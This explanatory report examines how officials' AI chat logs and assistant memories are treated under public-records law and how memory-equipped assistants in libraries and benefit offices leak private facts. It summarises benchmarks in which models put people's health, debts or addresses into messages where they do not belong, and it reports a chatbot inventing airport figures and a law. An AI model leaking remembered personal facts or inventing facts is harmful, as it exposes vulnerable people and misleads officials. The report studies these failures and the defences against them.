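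King County said in April 2026 that when employees use an assistant for county business, the prompts and replies are public records. The county follows the Washington State Archives, whose *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) extends the rule to work that employees do on personal accounts. How long a record must be kept depends on its content and function, as the table shows.

The software makes retention rules hard to follow. King County's version of Copilot Chat deletes conversations after 30 days, on the assumption that most are transitory, and the county warns staff that this setting is not the legal retention period. An employee who has used Copilot to develop a contract has to open the chat, copy each prompt and reply into another document, and file it under the right heading. Opening a reply in Word instead takes more steps and leaves out the prompts.

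Britain's Information Commissioner's Office enforces freedom-of-information law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the work staff do with AI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, including their prompts. If the tool keeps past conversations, the public authority holds them as recorded information and must search the tool when a request covers them. The authority should also move official material from the tool into its own records system, with a suitable retention period. It can't withhold AI-generated information just because the information is wrong, but releases it and tells the requester about its doubts.

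### The officer's conversation log

Federal guidance doesn't bind a city, so suppose first that the purchasing officer works for a federal agency. He relied on the conversation, since he started from its draft and cut local experience from 30 points to 25, so the draft is easy to classify as a record. The rest of the conversation stayed on the vendor's server, and the agency could argue that it never received it. Even if the agency accepts that the whole log is a record, it could classify the log as intermediary and destroy it once the criteria exist. The vendor's 30-day deletion would then be lawful, and the losing bidder would get the published criteria without the exchange that produced them. A careful agency might decide that it needs the log to defend the award and put it in the contract file, but the memo doesn't require that decision.

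In King County the log would be a public record from the first prompt. The retention period is less certain, because two rows of the table fit. The officer was developing a contract, which requires six years, but he was also drafting and editing, which has no set period. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) supports the longer period. It classes records as transitory when the assistant was used as a sounding board, but applies the rule for developing ordinances when the assistant was used to develop one. Scoring criteria for a public contract look much more like the ordinance. Schwabe, a law firm that advises Washington's ports, thinks prompts alone probably need no retention, much like a browser history, but that if an employee uses a reply, as the officer did, its content determines how long it must be kept. If he let the conversation lapse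 after 30 days, the county has probably lost a record it should have kept for six years.

If the request came in the first 30 days, a British council would have to search the assistant and disclose the conversation, subject to the usual exemptions. After that, the council could truthfully reply that it held nothing. It should have moved the conversation to its own system, but the Freedom of Information Act gives people access to the records an authority holds and does little to make the authority keep them.

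### The entry that outlasted the log

The three texts cover prompts, replies and logs but do not mention memory items, so anyone applying them to an item such as "values local experience" has to reason by analogy.

The British analogy is the easiest to draw. The entry is recorded information that the council's tool has kept. A council that must search old conversations can hardly leave out facts that the same tool has stored about the same employee.

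Washington's disclosure law also seems to cover the entry, because it applies to any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". In *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), as Schwabe recounts, a court held that automatically generated logs of internet access were public records, though no person had written them either. It is harder to tell how long the entry must be kept, because the county's schedule assigns each record to a task, while a memory item carries over from one task to the next. The officer's entry came from the snow contract and might shape next year's contract for road salt, and it isn't clear which contract would start the six-year retention period. An employee who follows the county's copying instructions exactly would also miss the entry, because the instructions cover only what appears in the chat.

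Under the federal analysis, the same memory may be a record at one agency and not at another, depending on which product each bought. Copilot stores memory items in the employee's own mailbox. The agency therefore controls them and already has them in one of its systems, and both facts count towards record status. ChatGPT stores its memory with OpenAI, so an agency could argue that the vendor passively retains it, which would count against record status.

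An office may accept that the entry is a record and still not find it. The losing bidder asked for everything about how the city chose the criteria, so a records officer would naturally search for "snow", "criteria" and the names of the bidders. None of those words is in the entry. In Copilot, a search limited to chats would also miss it, because Microsoft stores memories separately from prompts and replies. The bidder would have a better chance if he asked specifically for the officer's memory items, but he may not know they exist.

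### Can a memory be a "personal convenience"?

The National Archives treats prompts saved in an agency system as likely records if staff circulate them or use them for official purposes "other than personal convenience". Material that an employee keeps only as a reminder is probably a personal file, which the employee can throw away. The federal appeals court in Washington drew a similar distinction in *Bureau of National Affairs v. Department of Justice* (1984). It held that officials' appointment calendars and phone message slips were not agency records open to request, but that daily agendas one official's office circulated to staff were.

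A saved memory looks much like an entry in such a calendar. The officer never circulated it, and it serves his convenience by sparing him from repeating himself. One could add that his opinions about contractors who know the hills have always affected his drafts, and that no law has ever required him to write those opinions down.

But a calendar has no effect until its owner reads it, whereas the software puts a memory item into the prompt whether or not the officer remembers that it exists. He may not have thought about local experience when he asked for the criteria. If he then publishes a document based on that draft, the agency has relied on the note without his consulting it. The memo's test is whether the agency relied on the material in decision-making, and its wording doesn't require an official to have looked at it. So a note that shapes every later answer can't sensibly count as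 never relied on, at least after one of those answers is used in official work.

This argument covers too much. The entry "prefers short paragraphs" also shapes every answer, and nobody wants the National Archives to have it, so reliance can't be the only test. It would be reasonable to ask as well whether the entry concerns the substance of official business, such as a bidder, a criterion, a policy or a member of the public. "Values local experience" and "prefers vendor X" would pass this second test, while "prefers short paragraphs" would fail. Some entries will be borderline, such as "likes to emphasise cost", but records officers have long decided borderline cases about drafts and notes.

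The short federal schedules don't suit memory either. An agency could classify the item as an intermediary record, since the assistant used it to create the criteria, and delete it as soon as the criteria were finished, which is just when a bidder first has a reason to ask about it. If the agency keeps the item, the assistant goes on using it for later documents, possibly for years, and it becomes hard to describe the item as something the agency needed for less than 180 days.

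### What the released logs have shown

Reporters have already obtained a large number of officials' conversations with ChatGPT. Nate Sanford, a reporter for the Washington broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities in the state for two years of ChatGPT logs. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest, with thousands of pages from nearly every department (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*).

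Staff mostly used ChatGPT for routine tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. But an Everett employee also used it on an application for $7 million in federal housing money and to generate more than 20 letters of support for local leaders to sign. The chatbot invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and a state law that doesn't exist, and the logs show that staff caught many such errors. Officials might make more of this as a reason to keep logs, since the final documents alone wouldn't show that anybody had checked.

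The request also returned no logs from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so the services saved no history for her. She considered the work transitory and told Sanford that she now logs in. Some employees' logs end with the question "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the city had told them about the request and they were collecting their own records.

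A Bellingham city employee's conversation with ChatGPT led to an investigation. KNKX (2026) reported in January that the employee had asked for contract requirements that would "favor" the software company VertexOne over a competitor, Origin SmartCity. The employee was managing the replacement of the city's utility billing software and had already asked whether the city could skip competitive bidding, but the purchasing manager said no. Sanford (2026) reports in *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* that in March 2025 ChatGPT suggested five requirements that would help VertexOne, and two of them appear word for word in the city's final list. The employee later asked ChatGPT to tailor another requirement to exclude Origin SmartCity "without explicitly saying so", and that text is also in the list. At least 16 of the list's 350 requirements match ChatGPT's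 wording.

The employee then sat on the committee that scored the bids. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its five-year price was about $1 million higher. The requirements may not have decided the result, because staff from several departments had preferred VertexOne after demonstrations, before anyone wrote the requirements. The records contain no sign that the employee stood to gain. The mayor said there was "more context" than the records show, and the city expected its independent investigator to finish in early 2026.

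The prompts mattered because they stated the purpose, which official documents in such cases almost never do. Andrew Hamilton, a procurement lawyer whom Sanford interviewed, said that whistleblowers usually expose these cases. Under a 30-day storage setting like King County's, the March conversation would have been deleted in April, two months before the mayor approved the contract. The law would have required the employee to copy it into the files, but the employee would have had little reason to do so.

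Memory would have made the Bellingham case harder to discover, even with every log intact. If the assistant had stored "prefers VertexOne" in February, the employee could have typed just "draft the requirements for billing software" in March, and the assistant might have written requirements that suited VertexOne. The log would then contain an ordinary request and a plausible answer, and the only evidence of a preference would be in the memory.

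According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments this autumn. Some cited legal privileges and refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent all 1,974 sessions from a free ChatGPT account, going back to November 2023. They show that ChatGPT wrote most of a data-centre ordinance that the council passed 3–0. According to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), Spell learned a few weeks later that the city might have needed a public hearing first. He used the phrase in that title when he asked ChatGPT to help with an email on the subject. He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

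Spell's export went back almost three years because his account had kept everything. Cities have good security reasons to move staff to managed products with short retention periods, but reporters may then find much less.

### A minister's chat history

In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked for the full export of ChatGPT conversations belonging to Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, refused. It explained in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the export mixed personal conversations with official ones, and only the official ones were subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Separating them would take more than 24 hours of work, costed at £600, which is the limit beyond which a department can refuse a request. The department suggested narrower wording, and a month later it released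 a plain-text copy of the prompts Kyle had typed in his official role and ChatGPT's replies.

The contents were harmless. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "antimatter" and "quantum" meant. The disclosure still surprised some people, because earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories had failed. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that a search, unlike a chatbot conversation, was held not to produce new information. By that reasoning, a memory item is more open to disclosure than a search history, because the software produces new information when it writes one.

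The department also said that a ChatGPT export at the time contained the chat history, a file of data about the user's interactions, and any attachments. It did not list saved memories. A requester who asks for "the full export", as New Scientist did, may therefore get every conversation but not the saved memories.

### Too much to keep

Archivists also object to keeping everything. The Washington State Archives calls it "a strategy for chaos" because storing records isn't the same as managing them. A city with a thousand employees, each with as many sessions as Spell, would collect about two million sessions in three years, and a records officer would have to review any that a request covered. Kyle's department couldn't sort one man's history within its limit. The ICO suggests using search software, including AI, to find relevant records. This can shorten the work, but a person still has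 to decide what is exempt.

The other objection is that people think less freely if they expect their thoughts to appear in the newspaper. One Bellingham employee told ChatGPT about the difficulty of persuading the city to fund climate action and asked what to do. The question was reasonable, and the log of it is embarrassing but not very informative. Asking a colleague in person would have left no record. If the public can request logs of all such questions for years, staff may stop asking them, or ask on their own phones, where the city can't find or protect the records.

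Both objections are reasonable, but they are weaker against memory than against logs. A person's saved memories might fill a few pages, too little to bury other records. The fear of exposure is more serious, because a memory list gathers many details about the employee in one place. Disclosure laws already address part of this by exempting some drafts and internal opinions. Washington's exemption generally ends once the agency acts on the draft, so it would protect the officer while he was working on the criteria but not after the award, which seems about right.

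The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* offers a workable compromise. Agencies keep AI outputs that contribute significantly to important records or support decisions, and sometimes the prompts behind them, but can destroy most other prompts when they are no longer useful. If an agency can't keep the prompts it needs to keep according to its own risk assessment, it may have to reconsider whether AI suits the task. By the same reasoning, a purchasing office that can't record which memory items went into a draft should switch memory off when it writes criteria. The officer would then have to state his preferences in the conversation, so a single log would contain everything he had told the assistant.

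### When a staff assistant remembers a citizen

In February 2025 Bre Garcia, a Bellingham resident, emailed the city to complain that it hadn't ploughed her street. An employee pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply saying that crews had been out. The city sent the result with four words added. Garcia found out when reporters showed her a screenshot of her email in an official's chat history (Sanford, 2025, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*). The city handled another email the same way, from an elderly resident who had written that he couldn't afford his utilities.

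After Garcia's email, an assistant with memory might have stored "handles complaints about ploughing", which is harmless. It might also have stored "Bre Garcia, unhappy about snow response" or "resident can't pay utility bills". The last two are facts about people who never used the assistant and have no settings page where they could find them. Those facts could affect how the city answers the next email from the same person.

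When someone requests such records, a records officer reads each one, blacks out whatever an exemption covers, cites the exemption and releases the rest. In Bellingham and Everett, officers removed computer code for tracking homeless encampments, details of an open police case and material from performance reviews. Much sensitive personal information stayed in because it didn't meet the legal threshold. One exemption the officers used protects personal information in files kept on "employees, appointees, or elected officials", so it doesn't cover someone who writes in about a snowplough. Washington has other exemptions for particular groups, including welfare recipients, so the elderly man's privacy might depend on whether he had written to the city or applied for benefits.

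Memory items are hard to redact because they are short and lack context. An officer who reads "resident can't pay utility bills" may not know whom it concerns or whether other released records would identify him. Extraction programs such as Mem0 look for facts about the user, so if a caseworker pastes in a family's file, the software could store a client's diabetes as the caseworker's own. The officer might then withhold the item to protect the wrong person, or ask the caseworker about an illness she doesn't have. At least in Britain, an officer can't withhold an item just because it is false. Blacking out a name changes only the copy that the requester receives, and the assistant still uses the original.

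The purchasing officer's dialysis raises a similar problem for staff. Most records laws exclude purely private matters, but he mentioned his Thursday appointments while trying to move a deadline, so they have some connection with official business. Instead of removing the entry as private, a careful records officer would treat it as part of the record and withhold it under an exemption for health or personal privacy, which also leaves a trace that something was withheld.

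For most facts about citizens, deleting the memory item is better than redacting it. King County must keep its correspondence about a resident's complaint for three years, but duplicate copies have no set retention period. Garcia's email is in the city's email system, where records staff can find it, so the city can delete a memory item that merely repeats it without losing evidence. A librarian's assistant can delete a patron's stored question for the same reason, and the library's duty of confidentiality is another reason to delete it.

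An inferred memory such as "Garcia complains a lot" is different because no email contains it. If it led the assistant to write curter replies to her, it is evidence of how the city treated her, and deleting it would protect the city more than her. The city should copy it into her complaint file, where the three-year period and the exemptions apply, and then remove it from the assistant.

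## What the assistant itself may reveal, and to whom

A detective needs a warrant for a patron's memory items, and a losing bidder needs a records request for a city employee's, but someone using either person's account may need only to ask the assistant an ordinary question. If the patron's husband uses her library account to ask for something to do on Saturday, the assistant could suggest the free film at the branch "since money is tight at the moment", and so hint at her debts to the wrong person. The assistant might also include information where it doesn't belong, such as mentioning that she has no health insurance in a letter she requested to her landlord about a broken boiler.

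A list of secrets wouldn't prevent these answers, because the patron has good reasons to let the assistant use both facts. She told the assistant about the bankruptcy to get help with it.

### Five elements of a flow of information

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a better test. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) holds that privacy means personal information flows as the norms of its social setting allow, not that it stays secret. For example, people expect the tax authority to ask what they earn and a friend to keep quiet about their troubled marriage. To judge a flow, we need to know whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

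| Element | A patron asks a librarian about bankruptcy | A claimant reports her income to a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patron | The claimant, and often her household |
| Sender | The patron | The claimant, or her employer |
| Recipient | The librarian | The caseworker |
| Type of information | What she wants to know | Earnings, savings, rent, perhaps health |
| Terms | She asks by choice and in confidence, to get an answer | She must report it to receive the benefit, and the office may check it |

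Changing one element of an acceptable information flow, such as the recipient, can make it unacceptable. The assistant may share the claimant's income with the caseworker, even if the claimant would rather not mention it, but not with her landlord. If it withheld her income from the caseworker, it would be useless for handling her claim.

The table also helps show what memory changes. Nissenbaum gives the example of a video camera in a public street. The people it films can no longer see who is watching them, even if, as the camera's defenders can say, anyone might have seen them there. A library patron can likewise see the librarian who listens to her question, but she usually can't see which parts of it the software has stored or who will read them next. Both the recipient and the terms have changed. The library should have to justify that change, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

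Inferred memories are harder for the theory to handle. The patron's three questions to the assistant each went to a suitable recipient on familiar terms, but she never sent the inference "probably not a citizen". Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern plain facts are enough to govern what analysts derive from those facts. Librarians have a fairly clear answer, since the American Library Association tells them not to draw inferences about users. A benefits office can't adopt the same rule, because its staff sometimes have to use bills and addresses to work out who lives in a household.

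Norms can also conflict within one building. Nissenbaum warns against treating a context as a place. Many people, for example, fill in benefit forms at the library. An assistant helping a patron with such a form needs to know her income, but it doesn't need that information when she asks for a novel ten minutes later.

### Remembered facts in the wrong message

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) built *CIMemories* to test whether models make these distinctions. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each, on matters such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. They gave each person about 46 writing tasks, such as a loan application or a message to a landlord. GPT-5, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, judged which facts each task needed and which would be out of place. The researchers scored only the cases where all three judgments agreed.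 On average, a task needed about 7 facts, and about 84 were inappropriate.

They then pasted all of a person's facts into the prompt, in the format ChatGPT used for memories in September 2025, and had each model write every message five times. A violation is a fact that appeared at least once in a message where it didn't belong. Completeness is the share of needed facts the message included.

| Model | Violations (%) | Completeness (%) |
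|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69 | 58 |

The 25% for GPT-5 means that about a quarter of a person's facts leaked at least once across all the tasks and all five attempts, not that a quarter of its messages contained a violation. The figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with a single attempt at each. This growth is the main concern for a public institution, because a patron who had the assistant write one letter a week would pass 40 within a year and would probably not notice each leak.

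The models mostly recognised the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed and 14% of those it should not have received. Some disclosures were stranger. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen-3, a financial aid office was told about a change in blood-pressure medication, and a benefits coordinator in a personnel department received the case number of a divorce.

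*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 workplace scenarios, some from public administration. A single assistant held everything a team had told it and had to gather the facts for a decision, such as who should take on a job. The researchers told it to put privacy first, and every task could be solved correctly without any inappropriate fact. GPT-6 Astra still gathered 19% of the inappropriate facts, Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 40%, and the worst model, Kimi-K2.5, gathered 50%. These figures count any fact that turned up in at least one of three runs.

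GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gathered personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it gathered 36% of the private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical appointment that makes a colleague unavailable at ten. The purchasing officer's Thursday dialysis is this kind of detail, since he mentioned it to explain a deadline.

Human annotators agreed with the *PiSAs* labels for what was appropriate in 86.5% of cases and for who could see a fact in 80.6%. So people share most of these norms, but an institution that wants to enforce them will have to settle many disputed cases itself.

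### Facts that nobody stated

An assistant might work out that someone is in debt even if the library has told its software never to store that fact. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark that measures this kind of inference. Each of its 288 invented cases spreads a sensitive fact over several conversations, none of which reveals it on its own.

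In one case, an assistant learns in one conversation that "Wickerway Circuit" is a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for rent arrears. It learns in three others that the user's next payment follows a certain sequence, that this sequence is connected with Wickerway Circuit, and what the date is. Later she asks for a message to a letting desk about changing a payment date. The message needs to include the date, but not that she is repaying arrears or where.

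The researchers ran the conversations through six memory programs, including Mem0, and gave the stored items to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that they had told not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers tied the sensitive matter, the place and the date to the right person. The model disclosed 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory program, and 22.9% when it read the complete conversations. Across seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, disclosure rates for retrieved memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

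Models using memory programs disclosed less than models given full transcripts, partly because the programs had lost or failed to retrieve some of the history. But the programs also made some disclosures easier. In 15 of the 40 cases where a model using a program called A-Mem disclosed information, it had not done so after reading the whole history.

The links between items mattered as much as the items. When the researchers replaced the names and reference numbers that connected the records, but left the sensitive matter, place and date visible, disclosure from the itemised history fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. The patron's library account links her questions in March, April and June in the same way.

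### What the figures leave out

Neither benchmark tested a product that a library could buy. Vendors add their own instructions and filters around a model, and most select a few memories instead of pasting in all 147. Tests of commercial assistants have also found remembered facts in emails to other people, but the CIMemories percentages don't predict how often this happens in commercial products. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) surveyed the field up to November and found that the direct evidence on protecting memory came from controlled experiments.

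The tests can also understate or overstate how much assistants reveal. The judge in CIMemories counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it completely, so it missed hints. Counting the worst of five attempts makes the models look worse than they would in average use. MemJoin used models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and its tasks were so hard that Qwen3.5-9B completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of them with retrieved memories. Both tests used invented people whose lives are more dramatic than those of most patrons.

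A library that adapts a model to its own needs should retest what the model reveals. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how extra training that looks harmless can make a model share more private information. For instance, a model trained to be helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Filtering memory before the model reads it

All these tests rely on the model's judgement about facts it has already read. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes keeping facts out of the prompt if the current viewers shouldn't see them. When the software stores an item, it records the item's audience, meaning the people present in the conversation the item came from. In a new conversation, it fetches the item only if everyone who can see the conversation belongs to that audience.

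A married couple might together tell their caseworker, with the assistant taking notes, that their rent has gone up. The wife later mentions to the caseworker in private that she has opened her own savings account. The audience for the rent increase is all three people, while the audience for the savings account is only the wife and the caseworker. The software therefore retrieves both facts when the wife comes alone, but only the rent increase when the couple comes together.

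The software takes the list of people from the channel, for example the verified addresses on an email, and never from the model. If the list is missing or inconsistent, the software fetches only public items, since anyone might be watching. The rule also limits planted text, because a false entry that the husband slipped into memory would keep its original audience, whatever its wording.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, adds a rule for summaries. A summary of several items may be shown only to people who are in the audience of every item, unless the software writes a separate summary for each audience. A single summary of the couple's rent and the wife's savings could be shown only to the caseworker and the wife, so the assistant could not use it in the joint meeting, even for the part about the rent. A person can widen an item's audience only by an explicit decision about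 that item.

In the first test, on 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden item reached the prompt. The design guarantees this result as long as the lists are right, because the filter works by comparing two lists. The follow-up is more informative because Liu compared the filter with a program that fetched the most relevant items, using 10,000 simulated histories with several participants. The unfiltered program put forbidden items into 82% of its prompts, and the filter put them into none of 200,000.

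With the filter, the program's top five items also included 97% of the evidence viewers were entitled to, compared with 67% without it, because facts about other people had taken up places in the unfiltered program's top five. However, the unfiltered program gave answers that mixed people up in only 7 of 9,984 cases, compared with none with the filter, and Liu reports that such answers were too rare to establish an improvement.

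### Discretion compared with filtering

Telling the model to be discreet is the easiest measure, and it works well for some purposes. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, one short instruction stopped the assistant from drawing extra personal details out of users. Instructions are less effective at keeping information from people who should not see it.

| Measure | What tests found | Cost or limit |
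|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to be discreet | With MemJoin, a stronger instruction cut disclosure from 13.9% to 13.2% with A-Mem and from 11.1% to 5.9% with MemGPT, another memory program | In CIMemories, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out needed facts as well |
| Train the model in discretion | *It Takes Two* (2026) reports violations under 5% on CIMemories, against about 26% before training | The test used a small model, Qwen3-4B |
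| Check the answer before the user sees it | With MemJoin, disclosure fell to 0% and 0.3%; in *PiSAs*, the best checker cut violations by GPT-5.6 Sol from 25% to 6% | The checker in MemJoin needed to know what each task permitted; in *PiSAs*, the share of needed facts fell from 97% to 78% |
| Filter by audience | No forbidden item in 200,000 prompts | The software must know who is present, and the rule ignores the task |

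The last entry is the main weakness of filtering by audience. Filtering would keep the patron's debts from her husband if he used his own account, but it would not limit what goes into the letter to the landlord. She is the only viewer when she asks for that letter, so all her memories pass the filter. Liu states that the design does not cover norms among people in the same audience.

The filter is also strict in a way that people may find silly. If the wife and the husband each tell the caseworker separately that their daughter has moved out, the software stores two items with different audiences and cannot mention either when the couple visit together. Liu accepts this because software that inferred which facts people have in common would have to read and interpret the contents, and could be wrong.

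Even so, an institution should probably start with the filter, because it can check a list of names but not a model's discretion in advance. An instruction or an answer checker can then deal with the tasks. A library with separate patron accounts already gets much of the benefit, provided the software never searches across accounts.

### The shared terminal

A patron leaves a library computer to catch her bus and doesn't sign out. A man sits down and types "anything new for me?" Because her account is still open, the software treats her as the only viewer and retrieves all her stored memories. The stranger can read them even though the audience rule worked as designed.

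If he asks about a criminal charge, the software stores the question as hers, so the damage continues after he leaves. Liu's design does not store an item when it can't tell who was present, but that rule doesn't help here because the software has identified the wrong person with high confidence.

A library could set its software to treat the user of a public terminal as unidentified after a few idle minutes and ask for the card's PIN before fetching or storing anything. Without the PIN, the assistant would have only public items, which in a library means no memory of any patron. People who depend on the library's computers would then get the worst version of the service. The man with failing eyesight, for example, would have to enter his PIN more often than a patron with a laptop at home. The library could spare him most of the trouble by keeping "large print" as an ordinary display setting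 on his account, outside the assistant's memory.

An assistant can't tell whether someone is reading over a patron's shoulder. Before it mentions anything from her saved notes, it could ask whether to use them, which gives her a chance to check who is nearby.

### A parent on a child's account

A mother signs in with her fourteen-year-old son's library card to renew his overdue books. Based on his earlier reading, the assistant offers her more articles about living with a parent who drinks.

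An assistant that tells a mother what her son reads is again revealing information to the wrong person, but the norm is less clear than at the terminal. Some families would say that a mother may know what her son reads, and some state laws now give parents access to a child's library records. But a legal right to ask for a record doesn't require the assistant to volunteer it. If the mother asks at the desk, a librarian can check what the law allows and perhaps tell the boy. Once the assistant has revealed what he reads, it is too late to apply any rule.

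*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of shared assistants, suggests that models wouldn't reliably keep information from people who shouldn't see it, even if they knew who was asking. In its household scenarios, the assistant had each requester's verified identity and the access rules. GPT-5.4 with the full history in its prompt still failed to protect restricted information in 17% of the tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 18%.

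The mother did not want to read her son's questions, so the library could give parents a separate login for renewals and fines that has no access to the assistant. It could also keep the assistant's memory off for children unless they ask for it. The boy would have to start again on each visit, but he is better off repeating a question than having his mother find it. By contrast, when a woman manages her elderly father's account, he can decide which items she may see, and Liu's explicit grants would record his decision for each item.

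### One caseworker, many claimants

A caseworker handles the claims of both a woman and her former husband. The woman has moved because she is afraid of him, and she has given the office her new address. The caseworker asks the AI assistant to write to the man about his missing payslips, and the assistant's letter reveals the woman's new address by mentioning that the office has also written to her at 14 Mill Lane.

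The audience rule in its plain form doesn't prevent this, because it assumes one owner who belongs to every item's audience. If the caseworker is the owner, she is the only viewer while she drafts, so the software can fetch facts about every claimant. The remedy is to treat the letter's recipient as present. The software would then leave out the address, because the man receiving the letter isn't in its audience, but the caseworker has to name him before drafting starts.

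A stricter design gives each claim its own memory and opens one at a time. This suits most letters, but it gets in the way when the caseworker has a legitimate reason to compare files, for example to check whether two claimants are reporting the same child. The software could let her open both for that purpose and log that she did.

Adding shared memory can increase leaks. When Gupta and colleagues gave a team's assistants a shared store in addition to their private ones, the assistants gathered more of the facts they needed, but the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. In *GateMem*'s medical scenarios, adding the access rules to the search for memories kept violations at about 11% with GPT-5.4, but the assistant then answered only 37% of legitimate questions correctly, compared with 91% with the full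 history, which is too few for a caseworker to rely on it.

Even when each person's memory is kept separate, the assistant may reveal more from a file than a task requires. The woman's file may properly contain her income, her illness and her fear of her former husband, but a letter about her rent needs only her income. The office has to rely on the model to leave out the rest, or check what it writes. If a letter will leave the building, the caseworker should read the draft for details it doesn't need.

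### A danger to someone else

A patron asks the library's assistant how court protection orders work. She explains that her brother has bought a gun and has told her he will go to his former girlfriend's house on Friday.

The sender is the patron, but the subjects are her brother and his girlfriend, who has never used the assistant. The audience rule would keep the statement between the patron and the software, because neither the police nor the girlfriend was present. That is right for ordinary gossip, but here someone could die as a result. Contextual integrity is more flexible, because telling the police can be appropriate if the purposes of the setting support it. A librarian who heard this at the desk would probably call the police, and most people would think she was right.

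The assistant is a poor judge of whether to do the same. It can't see the patron's face or ask a colleague, and it may be reading the plot of a novel she is writing. Automatic reports would also require software to screen every patron's questions. The assistant should tell her plainly to call the emergency number and offer to connect her with a staff member straight away. If she accepts, the staff member can hear the threat from her and act on it. If she refuses, the library may fail to prevent a killing that an automatic report might have prevented.

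The assistant shouldn't store the statement as a memory item in either case. Doing so would help nobody and could do harm. The patron might sign in at the same terminal three weeks later with her brother beside her, and the assistant might ask whether things have calmed down since he bought the gun. The employee who handles the threat should keep any copy for the police.

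## Consent, default settings and vendor contracts

Nobody asked the patron with the work permit whether the library's assistant should remember her three visits. If the vendor delivered the product with memory on, the library left the setting alone, and she never saw it, then a product designer at the vendor made the decision for her. The patron, the library or the state legislature could make it instead. The patron knows which facts would hurt her, and the library chooses and configures the product, but only the legislature can bind every vendor.

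### What memory is worth to the people who need it

People with money often have an accountant, a lawyer or a family doctor who knows their history. People who depend on public services tend to meet a different clerk each time and have to explain everything again, which is tiring, and painful if the subject is a violent marriage. An assistant with memory would give them some of the continuity that other people pay for.

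Memory helps more when people find it hard to explain their needs, such as someone with a brain injury or little English. A man with failing eyesight gets large print without having to mention his eyes. Memory also helps with tasks that take months. An assistant that knows a patron sent her first form in March can warn her in May about the next deadline. A benefits office can also argue that memory creates less of a new record there than in a library, because the office already keeps a file on each claimant, while a library would otherwise know almost nothing about a patron.

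There is little evidence that public services have achieved these gains. Anthropic announced memory for the British job seekers' assistant as the aim of a pilot, before there were any results to measure. Participants in *Talk2Care* (2023), a test of a health assistant for patients, said they would like it to draw on earlier conversations, which shows demand but not benefit. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that research on AI and mental health still consists mostly of single sessions and short studies, which can't show what memory does over months.

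In South Korea, some local governments use an AI telephone service to check on middle-aged and older people who live alone. Researchers studied 576 calls to 66 people whose assistant had memory and 676 calls to 81 people whose assistant had none. People gave details about their health in 59% of the calls with memory and 27% of those without. Such details can show health workers who needs help. The two groups lived in different districts, and the researchers excluded people in the memory group whose assistant never brought up a memory, so the real difference may be smaller.

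Kaneko and colleagues found that memory led simulated users to reveal more, and they counted this as leakage. In the Korean study, a health service counted much the same effect as a success. Both judgments are reasonable, because the people who answered the service's calls had agreed to a health check, whereas a library patron who asks about bankruptcy is only asking for information.

A large American data set gives memory less support. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, by Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, analysed 4,415 calls between an AI care agent and patients with long-term illnesses. Each memory the agent used was associated with a call about two and a half minutes longer, or half a minute longer among completed calls. Longer calls also give the agent more time to use memories, so it's hard to tell cause from effect. Patients were no more satisfied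 when the agent used memories, but only 250 of the calls used any and the average patient had 1.05 calls, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. Eight of its nine authors work for the company that makes the agent.

The case for memory in public services rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. It gives libraries and agencies good reason to offer memory, but it doesn't show whether they should turn it on for people who haven't asked for it.

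### What librarians already require

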